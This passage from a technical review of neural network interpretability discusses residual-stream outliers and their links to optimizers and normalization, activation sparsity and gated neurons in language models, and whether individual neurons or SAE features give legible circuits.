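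The finding may not extend far beyond AlexNet. ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161 both use batch normalization, and Zhou and colleagues found detectors for more concepts in them than in any other architecture. Those networks also have far more units in the layer tested, and the older VGG network had the most concepts per unit. Still, batch normalization doesn't prevent legible units from forming.

The training task and the number of units also affected which detectors a network learned. AlexNets trained to recognize scenes had detectors for more concepts than those trained to recognize objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add color to black-and-white photographs had almost no color detectors, since it never received color as an input. Tripling the number of units in the last convolutional layer, from 256 to 768, produced detectors for many more concepts, but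 increasing it to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

### Outlier coordinates in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in the residual stream of large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. This conflicts with the earlier argument about matrices and their inverses, which implies that a language model's residual stream should have no special axes. If the model stored its features in arbitrary directions, even a very strong feature would spread over all the coordinates.

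Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its stream. Between 20 and 60 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes exceeded 6 in absolute value. To avoid depending on a cut-off, they also measured kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

The averages run over the coordinates of the stream for one token. (In the capacity theory, kurtosis instead described how one feature varies across inputs.) The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A sum of features in random directions should therefore have a kurtosis of about 3. The real stream's kurtosis was much higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers applied a random rotation.

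Kurtosis measures the shape of the activations' distribution, not whether the axes carry meaning. If 1,279 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and the last one is always 20, the kurtosis is about 74, even though the last coordinate carries no information about the input. Elhage and colleagues point out that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove the axes are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes could happen to have normally distributed values.

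#### Ruling out causes

The per-coordinate gain in LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the high kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates, which makes the model's calculations independent of the choice of axes. The new model performed equally well, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

They then tested whether a model benefits from keeping large and small values on separate coordinates, which could reduce rounding errors because computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss. Models trained with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream also learned as well as the original.

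When every layer of a rotated model used the same rotation, the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in the unrotated coordinates, but as high as before in the rotated coordinates that the layers' weights act on. When each layer had its own rotation, kurtosis was only slightly raised in the layers' rotated coordinates. The outliers therefore seem to follow the axes in which the model stores its weights, and to depend on many layers sharing those axes.

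This made Elhage and colleagues suspect Adam, the optimizer used for most language models. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square. With a learning rate η and a tiny constant ε, it changes the weight by:

−η m / (√v + ε)

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by −η times the gradient, where η is the learning rate. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0.1), SGD moves the first weight ten times as far as the second. Adam's first step moves both equally far, because it divides each component of the gradient by its own size. If we rotated the weights so that the whole gradient fell on one axis, Adam's first step would follow the gradient's direction. Unlike SGD's path, Adam's therefore depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues reached this explanation by elimination and said that they hadn't conclusively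 established it.

### Changing the optimizer

Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested whether Adam causes the outliers by training a model with 12 million parameters on short stories. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero using SGD with momentum, which averages gradients over several steps. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus concluded that Adam is the primary cause of the outliers.

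A larger set of comparisons suggests that Adam isn't the only one. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained GPT-2 models with about 130 million parameters and introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rule and rotates the result back. The models below all use RMSNorm. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

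| Optimizer | Gain in the normalization | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per coordinate | 230.4 | 26.6 |
| Adam | Single | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (Adam without averaging the gradient) | Single | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times longer training | Single | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times longer training | Single | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | 3.0 | 26.8 |
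| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

OrthoAdam removes the outliers with almost no loss in performance when there is a single gain, but they return when each coordinate has its own gain. Elhage and colleagues had shown that outliers can form without per-coordinate gains, but the last row suggests that these gains can also produce outliers when the optimizer doesn't favor the axes.

Attention also contributes. Attention heads normally have to distribute a fixed total of attention, and when nothing is relevant they tend to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The models in the table use a modified rule that lets a head attend to nothing. Without this change, OrthoAdam with a single gain had a kurtosis of 323. In longer training runs of the same kind, most of the remaining excess was at the first token, where kurtosis averaged 446, versus 20 elsewhere.

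He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also concluded that normalization and the optimizer act together. They call the coordinates of the stream "neurons", and their version of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so their figures aren't comparable with those above. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, switching from Adam to SOAP lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and the perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. SOAP also runs Adam in rotated coordinates, but it chooses the rotation from the gradients and updates it during training.

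He and colleagues also reduced outliers while keeping Adam. They removed the standard normalization layers, scaled down what each layer adds to the stream and controlled the attention scores separately. At 7 billion parameters, this kept the kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 for an ordinary model with similar loss.

*Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) supports the role of the optimizer with a theoretical bound, in which the main contribution to kurtosis growth is no larger under SOAP than under optimizers that adjust each weight separately.

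Muon, a newer optimizer, may have a similar effect. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers used a variant of it to pretrain Kimi K2. Muon adjusts a whole weight matrix at once. With M for the running average of the matrix's gradient, its step is proportional to:

(MMᵀ)^(−1/2) M

Replacing M with RM, where R is a rotation, multiplies Muon's step by R, so Muon has no preferred axes. But developers usually train the embeddings with Adam, and the embeddings write directly to the residual stream, so some preference for particular axes could remain.

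#### What this implies for neurons

These optimizer experiments measured the shape of activations, mostly in the residual stream, and didn't score descriptions of neurons. They therefore don't show that Adam makes neurons legible or that SOAP makes them less so. MLP neurons have a privileged basis under any optimizer, but Adam might still affect how closely features line up with it. Researchers could test this by training matched models with Adam and SOAP and scoring their neurons the same way.

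Work on activation functions has a similar gap. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) measures whether activation vectors cluster around particular directions in networks that compress and reconstruct images. The vectors usually clustered around the directions that the activation function singles out, but they avoided those directions in some small networks with an unusual activation function. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) isolates the activation function as one cause of such alignment and lists normalization and optimizers among other possible causes. A cluster around an axis is a reason to examine that axis, but it doesn't show that a person could describe what the axis represents.

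### Whether outliers have a function

The most extreme outliers, called massive activations, have nearly constant values and appear mainly at the first token or at punctuation-like separators. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes their coordinates as fixed and largely independent of the input. These coordinates come first in a ranking by size, but they reveal little about the text and are probably among the least useful to interpret.

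Researchers disagree about whether models need very large activations. *S2D* (2026) argues that their extreme size is a preventable by-product of Adam. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that they help the model control the scale of its other activations. RMSNorm divides every coordinate by the vector's root mean square, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. If 1,279 coordinates have a size of 1 and one has a size of 100, normalization shrinks the smaller ones to about a third of their previous size.

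*A Unified View* tested this by adding a learned multiplier for each coordinate just before RMSNorm, so that the model could produce the large value there instead of carrying it in the residual stream. In a mixture-of-experts model with 24.6 billion parameters, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988. The drop fits the paper's account, although a large outlier remained.

Outliers might also help during training. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that RMSNorm can amplify a gradient passing back to earlier layers by at most the largest gain divided by rms(x). A massive activation increases rms(x), which lowers this limit and could protect the stream from the unusually large gradients that attention sinks create. Models can apparently do without the outliers if they can achieve the same effect another way. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier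 work by Sun and colleagues in which models with explicit bias parameters in their attention layers didn't form massive activations.

These views are easier to reconcile if we separate an outlier's size from its alignment with a single axis. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotated trained language models so that no coordinate had outliers, without changing the output. The goal was to store the models' numbers in 4 bits, which is difficult when a few values are enormous. The rotation spreads a large component over many coordinates without removing it. A model could therefore need a large component in *some* direction, while the optimizer or the gain places it on a single coordinate.

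For the same reason, low kurtosis doesn't show that the large component has disappeared. In Kaul and colleagues' comparison, OrthoAdam reduced the largest activation from 432 to 43.5. But if a rotation spreads a value of 432 evenly over 768 coordinates, a common width for models of this size, each gets only about 16, so the large component could still be there.

### Removing LayerNorm after training

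LayerNorm makes neurons harder to study even if it doesn't favor particular axes. It divides the whole stream by σ, so changing one neuron's output also slightly rescales every input to the next layer. Researchers often ignore this effect by treating σ as constant.

Heimersheim made that approximation exact in GPT-2 Small by replacing σ with a fixed average. Replacing it everywhere at once broke the model, but the model recovered when he changed one normalization layer at a time and continued training between changes. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2 in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). The losses below are on held-out web text, and the models with LayerNorm received the same amount of extra training.

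| Model | Loss with LayerNorm | Loss without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 |

Longer training didn't close the gap. The XL model also had such high loss on a few sequences from another dataset that its average loss there rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

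Researchers often estimate how much a component directly changes the prediction by multiplying its output by the model's final weights while holding LayerNorm's σ fixed. For attention heads in the original GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate was 49% of the average effect, and removing LayerNorm reduced it to zero. Removing LayerNorm didn't improve another approximation, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation.

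The first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium normally grows to a size of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stayed between roughly 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that strongly favor the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so attention sinks don't depend entirely on that token having a huge vector. Baroni and colleagues had added a training penalty that discourages differences in size between tokens, but they saw the same change in vector size without it.

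They didn't test whether neurons became more legible, and there is little reason to expect a large change. The models had already formed their neurons with LayerNorm in place, and the extra training lasted at most 800 steps. The LayerNorm that appeared to improve ratings in the SoLU experiments differed because it came after the activation function and was there from the start of training.

Removing LayerNorm did disable a few neurons. The last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium contains "confidence neurons", which have large output weights but affect all next tokens about equally. They enlarge the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm shrinks everything else in it and the model's predictions become less confident. Replacing the activations of any of the top three with their average raised the original model's loss but had no effect on the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident.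 A description of what activates such a neuron could therefore remain accurate after the neuron has stopped influencing the predictions.

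## Existing language models: how often neurons fire and where they can be read

Developers usually choose a model's architecture for its performance and cost, and few researchers can afford to retrain a large model with a different architecture. But researchers can measure how often the neurons in existing models fire, and check whether legible neurons are concentrated in particular layers or at a particular point within a block.

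### Firing rates in ReLU models

In a newly initialized ReLU network, about half of the neurons fire on any input, because a random weighted sum is as likely to be positive as negative. Training lowers this share, as Li, You and colleagues found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022). In T5-Base, a language model from Google with 3,072 neurons per MLP layer, only 2.7% of neurons fired on an average token after training. The share ranged from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers. Deeper and wider versions of T5 had lower percentages, though in the wider ones the number of neurons firing went up.

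Li and colleagues recorded every neuron in the first layer on 409,600 tokens to check whether the low average came from a few neurons that always fire and many that never do. A few fired on about half of the tokens, but 93.5% fired on fewer than 10%. Every neuron fired at some point, the least active on about four tokens.

Neurons can fire rarely without representing anything a person would recognize, so these rates are promising for legibility but don't guarantee it. In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained image models on photographs with random labels and on images made of random pixels, which contain no curves or dogs to detect. The neurons still fired sparsely. Li and colleagues suspect that the training process causes this sparsity, and they showed in a simplified network that the first gradients push activations down.

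#### Dead neurons and token detectors

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran more than 20 million tokens of text and code through the models. In some layers of the largest one, over 70% of the neurons never fired. All of these dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

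Dead neurons make average density misleading. If 70% of a layer's neurons are dead and the rest fire on 10% of tokens, the average density is 3%, the same as in a layer where every neuron fires on 3%. Some neurons may also look dead only because they detect something very rare. A neuron that fires on average once every 20 million tokens has a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 20 million tokens.

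Voita and colleagues looked for token detectors among the neurons that did fire. A token detector had to fire at least 95% of the time on each of one to five tokens, and those tokens had to account for at least 95% of its activations. This test is much stricter than reading a neuron's top examples, because it covers weak activations too. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors among its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most of them responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter.

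More than 80% of the token detectors also made the token that triggered them less likely to come next. For example, a neuron that detects "title" makes "holder" and "sponsor" more likely as the next token and "title" less likely. Voita and colleagues interpret this as the model removing information about the current word that is no longer needed.

Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, whatever the token was. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons each fired within certain ranges of positions, and together they covered all 2,048 positions. These neurons are easy to understand when their firing rate is plotted against position, but their top examples look like a jumble of words. Larger OPT models didn't have neurons that alternated between ranges like this, and they relied on broader positional patterns.

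The 350-million-parameter model was an exception. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons didn't specialize in a few tokens as the other models' did. Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because it applies LayerNorm after each attention and MLP layer, while the others apply it before. If so, the placement of normalization matters for legibility, but the evidence is a single model that nobody retrained with the usual placement.

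### What counts as firing in current models

Current models use smooth, gated activation functions, so their neurons almost never output exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025), Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues therefore measured how many activations a model can do without. For each token, they kept the largest activations that together made up a chosen fraction of the layer's total absolute value and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, keeping 90% of the total means keeping the first three. They then lowered the fraction until the model's average accuracy on a set of tests fell by 1%.

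The table gives the share of values they could remove at that point. The layer's input is x, the gate value is SiLU(Gx) (with GELU instead of SiLU in Gemma), and a neuron's value is the product passed to the down projection.

| Model | Neuron values | Gate values | Layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1B | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% |
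| Qwen2.5, 7B | 61.0% | 37.3% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% |

Larger models generally tolerated more removal, similar to the trend Li and colleagues found in T5. The experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, reached levels similar to those of dense models.

These percentages measure robustness as well as sparsity, so they don't show that half of Llama's neurons fire on each token, and they aren't comparable with the 2.7% for T5. A list of normally distributed values isn't sparse in any useful sense, but its smallest half contains only about 20% of the total absolute value. A model might tolerate losing that half simply because the values are small. The last column supports this reading. The layer's input hasn't passed through an activation function, yet three of the five models tolerated considerably more removal there than in the gate values.

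#### Negative values

Many researchers treat a GELU or SiLU neuron as silent when the weighted sum going into its activation function is negative. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested whether models use these negative sums. They ranked neurons by how far the distribution of their sums differed from a bell curve, and chose the top 1% in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B. These models are gated, so the researchers set the gate's sum to zero whenever it was negative and left positive sums unchanged.

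Altering the top 1% of neurons raised perplexity a lot. Getting the same increase from the neurons whose distributions were closest to a bell curve required altering about 20% of each layer in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Even when the increases in perplexity were equal, only the change to the top 1% caused a large drop in the models' ability to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Most of that drop came from the early layers.

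One neuron in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, separated words such as "for" and "the" by giving them negative sums of different sizes, although their input vectors were fairly similar. If those sums were −3 and −1, for example, ReLU would turn both into zero, but GELU would turn them into −0.004 and −0.159, so later layers could still use the difference.

Kong and colleagues selected neurons with unusual distributions, and in these models the unusual part was mostly on the negative side. The experiment shows that some important neurons use negative values, but it doesn't show that most do. A method that ignores negative sums would describe those neurons badly.

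#### Four kinds of activation

A gated neuron multiplies the gate's value by a second weighted sum. Since both can be positive or negative, there are four combinations of signs. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, recorded how often each occurs for every neuron in OLMo-7B, using about 20 million tokens of its training data, and collected the strongest examples of each. One neuron in the last layer had a different pattern for each combination:

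| Gate's sum | Second sum | Neuron's value | Share of tokens | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Negative | Negative | 67.7% | Before adverbs such as "meanwhile" and "instead" |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | 17.3% | Where "again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |
| Positive | Positive | Positive | About 15% with the row below | No clear pattern |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | – | No clear pattern |

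The neuron's output weights promote "again", so the second row is the easiest to understand. But a list of only the neuron's strongest positive and negative values would leave those examples out. SiLU never goes below about −0.28, so the product is usually small when the gate's sum is negative. The largest positive values come from the third row, where Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern.

Their earlier paper described the same neuron with all its positive and negative values swapped. The two descriptions agree because the overall sign of a gated neuron's value is arbitrary, although the sign of the gate's sum is not. Researchers who compare gated neurons between models should therefore compare all four sign combinations, not just positive values with positive values.

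Gating may also make neurons more selective. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) found that a neuron's two sets of input weights are usually nearly at right angles to each other. They can still detect the same concept. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but both are 45 degrees from (1, 1). If a neuron used (1, 0) for both sets, its value would be positive for every input with a nonzero first coordinate, and large only when that coordinate was strongly positive. If it used (1, 0) for one set and (0, 1) for the other, a large positive value would require both coordinates to be positive. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. One neuron in OLMo-7B uses both sets of weights to check whether "well" is a likely next word, and fires strongly after "Oh". They inspected only a few neurons,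 chosen for their clear output weights, so we don't know how often double checking makes a neuron legible.

### Early, middle and late layers

The best evidence on how legibility varies with depth comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who trained sparse probes on the Pythia models. They found the most thoroughly mixed neurons in the early layers and the clearest ones mainly in the middle layers.

#### Phrases in early layers

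A model reads "social security" as two tokens, but the phrase means something that neither word means alone. Early layers therefore need to recognize a huge number of phrases. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 of them and found the polysemantic neurons described earlier, which also fire for many unrelated phrases.

A group of such neurons can still identify a phrase reliably. In Pythia 1B, Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all fired for "social security". Each activated more strongly for other phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. To see why this works, suppose there are a million phrases and each neuron fires for a random one in a thousand. About 1,000 phrases activate any given neuron, but the expected number of other phrases that activate all three is 0.001.

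Two-token phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one can end at any given token, so phrases that share a neuron never interfere directly. Rare features in toy networks have a weaker form of the same advantage.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that neurons in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers combined large input weights with large negative biases, as their idealized model of superposition predicts. This is weaker evidence of superposition, because the monosemantic neurons in Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks also had negative biases.

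#### Contexts in middle layers

In the middle layers, the probes found neurons that respond to the context of a whole passage, such as French, patent documents or code in the Go programming language. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in Pythia 1B fires on it only in Go code. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such contexts are important enough to have their own neurons. These contexts are also harder to store in shared neurons, since several can apply to the same token and each can be present to a different degree.

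Even these neurons don't exactly match the labels people give them. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments, and the French neuron also fires on French names in English text. A neuron in Pythia 6.9B fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighboring prepositions and some participles. Several neurons that seemed to detect particular kinds of athletes responded to anything about the sport. The apparent hockey neuron was an exception, and seemed to respond to Canada instead. These neurons are still legible, because a better description would predict when they fire, but probing for a human category won't automatically find that description.

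Gurnee and colleagues say the context neurons appear to be monosemantic but that this is extremely difficult to prove, because someone would have to define "French" precisely and then search billions of tokens for exceptions. A random sample could easily miss a very rare second feature, so they recommend looking at a neuron's strongest examples in kinds of text where it shouldn't fire.

#### Larger models

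On average, larger Pythia models represented a feature with fewer neurons, but the trend varied by feature. Some facts and contexts had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Parts of speech and compound words needed about the same number of neurons at every size, and some simple features, such as capitalization, took the fewest neurons in the smallest models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model may replace one neuron for text in capitals with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons, even if each were more specific than the neuron it replaced.

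#### Reconciling the evidence on depth

The clean token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT's early layers don't necessarily contradict this picture. They make up only about 0.2% of the neurons in the largest OPT model, so most of its other neurons could still be mixed. The two groups also looked for different things. There are only tens of thousands of tokens but a vast number of phrases, so a model with many neurons can dedicate some to single tokens. Voita and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the difference between the two halves of OPT. Early layers have enough neurons for a limited number of simple patterns, they argue, while later layers have far more concepts than neurons.

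How researchers measure legibility also matters. GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons predicted activations less well in deeper layers, so early neurons seem more legible. But a correlation score may favor neurons that respond to particular tokens, since GPT-4 can easily spot a repeated word in five excerpts. The early Pythia neuron with German words in most of its top examples would look misleadingly easy to interpret by that method.

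Neurons in Elhage and colleagues' SoLU models differed by depth in a similar way. Many early neurons combined tokens into words and phrases, middle ones responded to more abstract concepts, and late ones helped turn words back into tokens. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' results for the early and middle layers, but the SoLU models had a special activation function.

Gerstner and Schütze compared each neuron's input weights with its output weights in 12 gated models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Neurons in the early-middle layers of all 12 tended to strengthen or elaborate on the direction they detected, while neurons in the last few layers tended to weaken it. The neurons that weaken their own input were harder to understand, because they promote a word while other parts of the model counteract them. In GPT-2, which is older and ungated, such neurons are mostly in early layers,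 as are OPT's token detectors that suppress their own tokens. Findings about what each layer does in an older model may therefore be wrong for a current one.

### Neurons or the layer's output

Researchers can read an MLP layer at its neurons or at the vector that the down projection produces from them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much this choice matters in a study of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should give "have" a higher probability than "has". Changing the subject to "secretary" should make "has" the more probable verb.

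To find a circuit, they scored how much each unit contributed to the preference, using 300 pairs of sentences, and kept the units with the highest scores. They tested the circuit on 40 new pairs, with every other unit fixed at its average value. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb (the difference between its scores for the two verbs), then:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(no units)) / (m(full model) − m(no units))

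A circuit gets a score of 1 if it reproduces the full model's preference. Another test was to remove the circuit and keep everything else, which should eliminate the preference if the circuit includes everything relevant.

Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. Arora and colleagues think this is because the neurons have a privileged basis and the outputs don't. If a single neuron in a layer matters for the task, a circuit of neurons has to include only that one. But the neuron's column in the down projection generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 output coordinates, so a circuit of output coordinates has to include a large share of them to preserve the neuron's contribution. The optimizer may give the residual stream's axes some special status, but evidently not enough to prevent this spreading.

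The result also helps explain why neurons had a poor reputation, because earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often used the coordinates of the MLP output as their "neurons".

#### How the scoring method changes the circuit

The size of a circuit also depends on how well researchers choose its units. A poor scoring method includes units that don't matter and misses some that do, so the circuits it finds can be much larger than the smallest circuits with the same faithfulness.

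Arora and colleagues first used integrated gradients. This method moves each unit's activation in steps from its value on the altered sentence to its value on the original one, and calculates at each step how sensitive the preference is to a small change in the activation. It then multiplies the average sensitivity by the total change in activation. With this method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

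Arora and colleagues then switched to RelP, which calculates the sensitivity only once, in a simplified version of the model. RelP treats the attention weights, the divisor in RMSNorm and the sigmoid in SiLU as constants, so most of the model becomes linear. The multiplication in a gated layer needs a correction, because multiplying each factor by its gradient counts the product twice. If the factors are 3 and 2, each gets a contribution of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves these contributions so that they add up to the actual product, 6. The simplification affects only how RelP scores units. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

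With RelP, about 200 neurons scored almost perfectly on both tests, matching the SAE features. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units. By that count, a six-token sentence has about 2.75 million units, so the circuit contains fewer than one in 10,000 of them. Neurons also did much better than MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models and when the researchers scored units without altered sentences.

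### Neurons or SAE features

Neurons have practical advantages over SAE features. They come with the model, so nobody has to train or store another network. They also reproduce the layer's output exactly, whereas an SAE leaves an error that may contain something important. In their comparison, Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include this error as a unit, even though nobody can interpret it directly.

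However, a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to understand. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) notes that SAE features score higher than neurons on standard interpretability tests, and transcoder features score higher still. Some of this advantage may arise because these tests can favor units that rarely fire. The paper also argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, the choice between neurons and transcoder features matters less than the scores suggest, at least for those features.

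#### Following a question through the neurons

To see whether neurons could also explain a chain of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions from earlier work and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a chosen factor. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

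Changing the strength of one neuron alone, described as firing on the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals, switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2, by contrast, swapping a single neuron never changed the answer as predicted. But Arora and colleagues chose the state-capital neuron because it had the highest score in its group, so it isn't typical.

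The tidy groups leave out 234 neurons, most of the circuit, that also contributed to the answer. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. They also excluded 12 neurons that were always active and appeared in the circuits for every task. Those neurons may be important to the model, but we can learn little about any particular question from what activates them.

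#### The same neurons on other text

The grammar sentences follow four templates, so they test only a small part of each neuron's behavior. A neuron that responds to both plural nouns and recipes would seem to respond only to plural nouns, because none of the sentences contains a recipe.

The neurons' behavior on ordinary text shows that this is a real problem. Some neurons in the grammar circuit do respond to related things there. One has positive values for plural nouns in several languages, and another has large values before forms of "to be". But for another neuron, which helped the model track whether the subject was singular or plural, the descriptions link positive values to the word "Times" and negative values to words that introduce lists. Those descriptions may be inaccurate, but nothing in them suggests a role in grammar.

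The contrast is even sharper in arithmetic. Arora and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the answer. One neuron contributes more when the answer ends in 1 than when it ends in another digit, in 99.9% of such pairs of sums, but its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. Another neuron contributes mainly when the answer ends in 7, and its description mentions years such as 2017 and 1797 in texts about US presidents. Those years also end in 7, so a person who saw both sets of inputs might guess the connection.

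## Changing the inputs on which neurons are examined

Suppose a neuron responds equally strongly to two unrelated features, A and B. In one corpus (a collection of text), A occurs once per thousand tokens and B once per million. A strong example is then about 1,000 times as likely to contain A as B, so the chance that a list of 20 top examples includes even one B is:

1 − (1000/1001)²⁰ ≈ 2%

Anyone reading the list would almost certainly conclude that the neuron detects A. In a corpus with the rates reversed, the same neuron would seem to detect B. If A and B were equally common, the chance of missing one of them would be about one in 500,000.

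Reading a longer list helps, but slowly. In the first corpus, a reader needs about 700 examples for an even chance of seeing a B, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

The size of the corpus matters too if one feature activates the neuron slightly more than the other. Suppose every B produces a slightly higher value than any A:

| Tokens searched | Expected number of Bs | Top 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
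| 100,000 | 0.1 | Usually all A |
| 10 million | 10 | About half A and half B |
| 100 million | 100 | All B |

The early Pythia neuron whose top examples were mostly German words may be like the case in the last row, since those examples came from a search of 10 billion tokens.

### One coordinate, several apparent meanings

BERT is a Google language model that reads a whole sentence at once and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each token. It adds a special marker at the start, and researchers often use the marker's final vector to represent the whole sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran sentences from four corpora through the model and looked for meaning in single coordinates of that vector. They call these coordinates "neurons", though the coordinates aren't MLP neurons.

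One of them, neuron 221, seemed to have a clear meaning in each corpus they describe, but never the same one:

| Corpus | Sentences | Strongest examples for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Questions about what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Events, with the date at the start |
| Novels | 198,085 | Characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

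The fourth corpus was a random sample of 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had annotators look for a shared property in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top examples or random ones.

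| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 random sets | 14% | 48% | 38% |

On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The counts for the separate corpora total only 25 sets, so it isn't clear how many of the neurons the annotators examined in more than one corpus. The samples were also too small to rule out a gap of up to about 20 percentage points between neurons and random directions. Still, a pattern among ten top sentences is weak evidence that a neuron is special, because random directions produce such patterns about as often.

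#### Why random directions look meaningful

According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, the corpora occupy different regions of the space of possible vectors, and a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction often share a topic. For example, suppose sentences about songs have a value near 5 along some direction, sentences about battles are near 3, and everything else is near 0. The direction will seem to represent songs if the sentences come from a website with many questions about songs, and battles if they come from an encyclopedia with few songs and many battles.

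Their measurements partly support this explanation. They scored how closely the top sentences resembled one another compared with how closely each resembled its nearest neighbors. The score averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one, a statistically significant difference. But the scale runs from 0 to 1, so even the sets with patterns were far from tightly clustered.

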